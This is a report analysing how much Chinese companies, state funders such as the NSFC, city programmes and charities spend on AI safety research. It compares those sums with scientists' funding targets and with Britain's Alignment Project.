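An outsider can't tell whether any of these eight companies spends a third of its R&D budget on safety, or even a tenth. That secrecy is common to the whole industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead in the quality of their published safety practices, while two other American companies, xAI and Meta, are close to the Chinese companies overall. The clearest Chinese weakness is in safety frameworks, where DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got the only failing grades.

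Z.AI's survey answers were better than its grade in some respects. The company reported a written policy of telling regulators if a model proved too dangerous to release, which neither OpenAI nor xAI had. It also said that before releasing its latest model, it had trained versions to be good at dangerous tasks in areas including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Such training shows what a determined criminal could get out of a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI and xAI had not done it, though OpenAI had tested versions without safeguards and argued that this was enough for models it keeps on its own servers. If Z.AI did all this thoroughly, it must have a capable team, but the company said the team's size was confidential.

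### Why they don't do more, and what critics answer

Chinese developers have less money to spare than their American rivals. Jun Xu, an investor quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that the market for AI depends on the cost of the office work it can replace. Chinese salaries are much lower than American ones, so the same AI tool is worth less in China. A company with thin margins will find it hard to pay for a safety team that its customers never notice.

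People in the industry also blame American chip restrictions for leaving them with too little computing power for safety tests. The shortage is real, but Xu doesn't think chips are China's main problem, and xAI and Meta got similar grades without facing those restrictions. Much of what the Future of Life Institute (2025) found lacking would also take few chips to fix, including incomplete safety frameworks, poor disclosure of risk assessments and weak whistleblower policies. A company could fix most of these problems by writing better documents and policies, if its chief executive supported the work.

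Existing rules take up staff time too. By the end of August 2025, 538 generative AI services had completed their filing with the state and another 263 applications had registered, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, a report on the use of generative AI in China. Filing requires content tests, so a manager could reasonably feel that the company already spends plenty on *anquan* (safety or security). But a model can pass all of these tests and still help someone make a pathogen, so they can't replace the research the scientists asked for. Huawei's project suggests that a company can find a thousand chips for safety when the state cares about the result.

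Seed's managers made a commercial case for spending more in their recruitment notice, writing that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. This is convincing for AI agents, since no bank will let an agent move money if it ignores instructions. The case is weaker for biological weapons, because the bank loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make one. Competition alone will therefore not lead companies to fund all the research that Yao and his colleagues wanted.

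Chinese companies are also finding money to grow. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), Z.AI planned to use the proceeds of a domestic share listing to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department. If every department exactly doubles, DeepSeek will have twice as many people working on safety, but they will make up the same share of the company.

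## How much public and charitable money reached AI safety research

China has no official figure for spending on AI safety research. Public money should still be easier to trace than company money, because state funders advertise their programmes and often give the size of each grant. Outsiders can count only a few calls for proposals, some city programmes and national totals for charitable giving. The safety topics identifiable in the national calls are worth roughly 9 million yuan over two years, slightly less than the largest single grant offered by one British fund.

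### Why there is no official figure

The NSFC, the main state funder of basic research, sorts its grants by discipline rather than purpose. Applicants to its 2024 programme on data science and AI had to choose a code under F02 (computer science) or F06 (artificial intelligence), according to *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), a notice from NYU Shanghai to its researchers. A project on keeping a model under human control could carry the same code as one on making a model cheaper to run. To separate safety projects from the rest, someone would have to read every grant's description and judge the unclear cases individually.

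Searching grant titles for *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", wouldn't reliably identify AI safety research. It would return projects on data protection and political content, and miss an interpretability project whose title doesn't include the word.

State-backed laboratories rarely publish their budgets, and even a published budget might not show how much they spend on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, and safety is not its stated focus, but its researchers have built several safety tests. The same engineers can use the same chips to train a model and later to test it by attacking it, so only the laboratory's managers could say how much of its spending goes to safety.

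The scientists wanted a share of AI research spending, which the NSFC does not report separately. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, puts the foundation's science funding at 41.86 billion yuan for 2026, but that covers every science, from mathematics to medicine. A third of it, almost 14 billion yuan, would be more than the scientists wanted.

### What the national programmes offered

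The clearest sign of public money for AI safety is the NSFC's special programme of November 2024. Its officials named "inadequate governance and safety frameworks" among the weaknesses of Chinese AI research, next to high costs, scarce data and a lack of breakthroughs. They offered 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects lasting two years, and put three of the 12 topics under the heading of governance and security:

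- evaluating whether people can trust their interactions with intelligent machines;
- the theory behind "intrinsic security and controllability" in models;
- recognising AI-generated content and aligning it with ethical values.

The second topic is closest to Andrew Yao's concerns. The third could fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, but it could just as easily fund better content filters, because in China work on "ethical values" could include censorship as well as philosophy.

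Two months later the NSFC advertised a larger programme with no such heading. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) covers "explainable and generalizable" AI methods and lists 17 topics, none of which mentions alignment, misuse or human control. The foundation planned about 15 small grants of 400,000 yuan each, six medium ones of 3 million and three large ones of 8 to 12 million, for a total of 48 to 60 million yuan.

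The programme is less about safety than the word "explainable" suggests. Its officials wanted to fix AI's poor robustness and poor explainability, and both are among the nine research areas that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues listed. But nearly half of the topics are applications in science, medicine and engineering, such as virtual cells, rare diseases, chemical reactions and new metals. Several others are about new designs for AI models, including ones that imitate the brain. One of the three large grants was for a new kind of general-purpose model, which the winners would have to train from scratch on at least a trillion fragments of text. At its maximum size, that grant would be worth more than all three safety topics in the 2024 programme combined.

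The national major programme on new-generation AI probably matters more than either, but its public notices give almost no information about its content. Shanghai's science commission accepted applications for the first batch of 2025 projects from 7 to 30 November 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) explains how to apply and who may lead a project, but gives no topics or amounts. The first 2026 round opened in June 2026. Researchers had to log in to a government system to see its topics, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026).

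| Programme | Opened | Topics on safety, alignment or control | Per project | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC special programme | November 2024 | 3 of 12 | 2–3 million yuan on average | 35 million |
| NSFC major research programme | January 2025 | None of 17 by name | 0.4, 3 or 8–12 million | 48–60 million |
| National major programme, first 2025 batch | November 2025 | Not in the public notice | Not stated | Not stated |
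| National major programme, first 2026 round | June 2026 | Not in the public notice | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows leave a large gap. The national major projects that Shanghai institutions won in 2025, in all fields, averaged about 27 million yuan each. One AI safety project of that size would be worth three times as much as the safety topics in the 2024 programme.

The rules also limit how much funding a small field could absorb. Someone who already leads a project in this programme or in the National Key R&D Programs can't apply to lead another. Each leader must work on the project for at least six months a year, and core team members may belong to no more than two such projects. These are sensible precautions against professors who collect grants, but if funding grew, a field with few senior specialists would soon run out of people to lead the work.

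### Ten per cent and one third of a real programme

The 2024 special programme is the only one of the four with both a stated total and a safety heading, so it is the best place to test the scientists' targets. The calculation needs some assumptions:

1. The NSFC spent the full 35 million yuan.
2. All 12 topics count as AI research, so the targets apply to the whole sum.
3. The foundation funded one project on each topic, all of the same size. It needed at least 12 projects to spend 35 million yuan at an average of no more than 3 million, and 12 equal projects would get about 2.92 million each.
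4. All three governance and security topics count fully as safety.
5. Only direct research costs count, because those are what the foundation published.

The three safety topics get 8.75 million yuan, or 25 per cent of the programme's funding. That is well above Zhang Ya-Qin's target of 10 per cent (3.5 million yuan), but it falls short of the call for one third (11.67 million yuan) by 2.92 million yuan, the equivalent of funding one more topic.

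This result is much better than the field's complaints about a lack of money would suggest, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If only the topic on security and controllability counts, safety gets 8.3 per cent, which is below even the lower target. The share also depends on which projects win funding. If the NSFC funded 15 projects of 2.33 million yuan each, safety's share would be 20 per cent with three safety projects and 40 per cent with six, which would exceed the one-third called for.

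One programme with an unusually visible safety heading also makes a flattering sample. Adding the major research programme of January 2025 brings the total to between 83 and 95 million yuan. Ten per cent of that is 8.3 to 9.5 million, and one third is 27.7 to 31.7 million. How much of it went to safety depends on what one counts:

| What counts as safety | Safety money (yuan) | Share of both programmes |
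|---|---|---|
| The 2024 topic on security and controllability | 2.9 million | 3–4% |
| All three governance and security topics from 2024 | 8.75 million | 9–11% |
| Those three, plus three 2025 topics on theory and reliability | 13.2 million | 14–16% |
| The three 2024 topics, plus the entire 2025 programme | 57–69 million | 68–72% |

The third row includes 2025 topics on deep learning theory, how large models work, and combining AI systems with formal logic to make them more reliable. The first two are among five topics that share about 15 small grants, so on average they would get three grants each, or 2.4 million yuan together. The logic topic is one of nine competing for six medium grants, so on average it would get two thirds of a grant, or 2 million yuan, though it can only get a whole grant or none.

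The second and third rows give the most reasonable counts. The first leaves out work that most safety researchers would consider theirs, and the last includes virtual cells because the programme has "explainable" in its title. By the second and third counts, safety got about a tenth of the two programmes, which is close to what Zhang proposed and at most about half of what he and Yao had asked for with their foreign colleagues.

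That doesn't mean China has met the 10 per cent target. These programmes total less than 100 million yuan, while Shanghai's researchers alone won 3.91 billion from the NSFC in 2025 across all sciences. Ordinary NSFC grants, whose subjects scientists choose themselves, could include a lot of safety work or hardly any. The calculation also uses advertised plans rather than grants awarded, and it leaves out companies, which do most of China's research.

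### City programmes

In April 2025 Shanghai's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory advertised one-year grants for basic research on large models. They offered 500,000 yuan per project, with up to two projects on each of nine technical topics, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025). One topic was explicitly about risk, and covered identifying AI-generated text, images and other content and tracing the model that made it. It could receive at most 1 million yuan out of a possible 9 million, or 11 per cent. A project that the organisers rated excellent could get another 1 million yuan in a second phase.

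A second topic, on models whose output people can trace to its sources, overlaps with interpretability. Counting it as safety research would double safety's share to 22 per cent. But its stated purpose is to make a language model's knowledge easier to trace and explain, which also matters to any company that sells a chatbot.

Three of the other topics were about making AI more autonomous: robots that teach themselves new skills, models that "evolve" by themselves as conditions change, and agents that plan long tasks. None of the nine was about keeping such systems under control. This is surprising because the laboratory's director promotes the 45-degree law, under which safety should advance as fast as capabilities. The laboratory's own staff do study loss of control, so it may have wanted outside help mainly with other things, but university researchers could not join that work through this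 programme.

Beijing's city government has not published a budget for Beijing-AISI, but its spending on AI development is easier to find. Lawfare reports that Yizhuang, an economic development zone in Beijing, gives out 100 million yuan a year in computing vouchers. The zone refunds 30 per cent of what a company pays for computing, up to 20 million yuan. Hangzhou's programme is worth 250 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to about 40 companies in its first batch in March 2025.

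These three schemes total about 550 million yuan, more than 60 times the value of the safety topics in the NSFC's 2024 programme. They aren't safety funding, though a company could presumably use some of its computing time for safety tests. A city that wanted more testing could refund a larger share of the cost of computing for safety tests, such as 60 per cent instead of 30. A company that spent 10 million yuan on this computing would then get back 6 million instead of 3 million, and the extra 3 million could easily be counted as safety funding. There is no report of a city doing this.

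### Charitable money

Private donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety in the United States and Britain, often before governments took an interest. Chinese researchers are far less likely to find such a donor. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, Nick Corvino described the funding for independent safety researchers in China as "basically no money". He also found few established full-time jobs for them, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

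Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and a partner, Yishan Data, estimated that Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, including 14.6 billion for scientific research. If 0.1% of the research money went to AI safety, the field would get 14.6 million yuan a year, more than three times the annual value of the NSFC's 2024 safety topics. The estimate doesn't separate AI from other research, so the actual amount could be zero or much more than 14.6 million.

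Little of the money seems to reach independent groups, possibly because companies made 77 per cent of the donations and individuals only 22 per cent. A company that wants goodwill has reason to prefer a famous university to a small group of young researchers whose work might show that its products are dangerous. The wealthy individuals who backed AI safety in the West were often willing to fund obscure groups, and China has fewer such donors.

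Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit can legally fund AI safety research in China only if it registers an office there or files each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. For example, a London foundation without a registered office could fund a small Beijing group that tests models for deception only if a Chinese organisation agreed to file the project. The money would have to go through that partner's bank account, and the partner would have to keep separate accounts for it.

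A university can manage this paperwork and may do so often, but a new group with no institutional sponsor has to persuade a partner to take responsibility for foreign money spent on a subject close to national security. The amount may be too small to be worth the partner's trouble.

The political rules for domestic charities have also tightened. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that the rules and the shortage of donors favour research inside established institutions, and that commercial safety firms must rely on paying customers. He is probably right, although the amendment doesn't stop anyone from giving to AI safety. After the Third Plenum of 2024, a donor could present such a gift as support for Party policy.

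The NSFC's two AI programmes don't fill the gap, because both required applicants to have a senior professional title and a host institution, and excluded postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Young scientists can still seek state money through the NSFC's separate youth programmes and the national major programme, which accepts project leaders who have a doctorate but no senior title. Even so, Corvino's complaint is very similar to the one Fu Jie made to Sixth Tone almost three years earlier.

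Some new organisations are nevertheless appearing. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, sat in on the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. A hub could give independent researchers a place to work and a partner to handle donations, if it has the money and legal status.

### More papers, but from what money?

Chinese researchers are publishing more on frontier AI safety. Their monthly output rose from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 the following April, according to EconoTimes's account of Concordia AI's 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, released on 14 July. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI had counted 11 key groups and nearly 15 papers a month.

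For the 2024 count, Concordia AI's staff collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before a journal or conference has accepted them) that were relevant to frontier AI safety and to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution". Both criteria require judgement, such as whether a study of biased chatbots is about frontier safety, or whether two authors in Hangzhou made a substantial contribution to a paper with ten colleagues in California. As long as Concordia AI makes these judgements consistently from year to year, the trend is useful even if the exact number is debatable.

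However, two single months are weak evidence of a growth rate. AI researchers often post papers around conference deadlines, so April and June may differ for reasons unrelated to safety. The increase since 2024 is too large for deadlines alone to explain. But the counts don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown, because they don't include a total for all Chinese AI papers.

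Paper counts are an even worse guide to spending. Two students with a free open-weight model and a few days of computing time can write a paper on tricking a chatbot. Training several versions of a large model to see which is easiest to control might cost millions of yuan. The 57 papers from April would have cost 5.7 million yuan in total at an average of 100,000 yuan each, or 57 million at an average of 1 million. Nobody has published an average, and most of the growth could be in cheap papers.

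The subjects in the 2024 collection make this plausible. Concordia AI found a lot of work on robustness, including jailbreaks, and more attention to tests for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse. Research on interpreting frontier models seemed more limited. Much jailbreak research is cheap, but looking inside a very large model requires enough chips to run it and full access to its workings.

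The source of the money is unclear too. A university group may pay for a paper from an NSFC grant for other research, a company contract or the professor's ordinary budget, or a student may do the work unpaid. The rise in papers is good evidence that more people in China now work on AI safety at least some of the time, but this could be due to more funding or to more enthusiasm with the same funding.

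### Compared with a British fund

Britain's Alignment Project is the easiest comparison because it is a separate fund with a published size. AI Safety Newsletter reported that it launched with £15 million, or about 142 million yuan at an assumed 9.5 yuan to the pound. Its largest grant, £1 million, is worth 9.5 million yuan. The three safety topics in the NSFC's 2024 programme were worth 8.75 million yuan in total.

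The British fund is therefore about 16 times as large. Researchers are cheaper to employ in China, so the real difference is smaller. Even if the same money bought three times as much research in China as in Britain, the British fund would still pay for more than five times as much. The comparison leaves out safety work that either country pays for through ordinary science grants. It also counts the Alignment Project as British spending, although the project is a global fund and some of its money goes to researchers outside Britain.

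The bigger practical difference is that the British fund, unlike the NSFC programme, exists to pay for alignment research. In late 2024, a Chinese professor who wanted to study how to control advanced models had to compete under a single topic for perhaps one grant. No comparable Chinese fund is publicly known. The NSFC could afford to create one. Its science funding is due to rise by 2.4 billion yuan in 2026, according to CGTN, and a fund the size of the Alignment Project would take about 6 per cent of that increase.

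### Did the scientists' calls bring in more money?

The 2024 programme is the strongest evidence that the calls influenced funding. The NSFC announced it 13 months after the first one-third call and four months after the Third Plenum. It gave safety its own heading and wrote that China's safety frameworks were inadequate. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan had argued this publicly for a year, and the NSFC takes advice from senior academics, so they may well have helped to get controllability onto the list of topics.

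The foundation's stated aim was to make China more competitive in AI, and it set no target for the share of funding that should go to safety. One of its three safety topics also matched needs the government already had. Regulators wanted ways to recognise AI-generated content and to make chatbots respect approved values, and they would have wanted these even if nobody had called for a third of funding to go to safety.

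Safety did not appear again in the larger programme that the NSFC advertised two months later. One would expect it to if the calls had persuaded the NSFC's leaders to spend more on the subject, so its absence also suggests that the calls did not have a strong effect. But the 2025 guide was one year's instalment of a longer programme, and its designers may have settled its aims before the calls reached them.

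The papers don't settle the question either. Concordia AI's first collection starts in April 2023, six months before the one-third call, so some Chinese researchers were already working on frontier safety. Since then, language models have improved and become far more widely used, free Chinese models have made experiments cheaper, and companies have started to worry about agents that misbehave. Any of these could have drawn people into the field. The scientists' warnings probably drew some too, especially students at Tsinghua, but nobody has measured their effect.

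A slower, indirect effect is more plausible. Singer and colleagues think the scientists' international work helped make AI safety a legitimate priority for Chinese policymakers, though it still ranks below growth. That legitimacy can lead to funding, because officials no longer have to justify safety research as a subject, but it can also lead to more regulation without more research. After Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at WAIC in July 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wrote that it was still unclear whether such signals would speed up technical safety research or bring "a tighter regulatory grip on the industry".

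The national major programme would provide the best test. Both of its recent rounds opened after the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which called for more investment in interpretability, transparency and safety. If the guides for November 2025 and June 2026 include large projects on keeping AI under control, and earlier guides did not, that would be good evidence that official statements had led to funding. Thousands of Chinese researchers are eligible to log in and read the guides, and any of them could quickly answer the question by publishing each topic and its budget.
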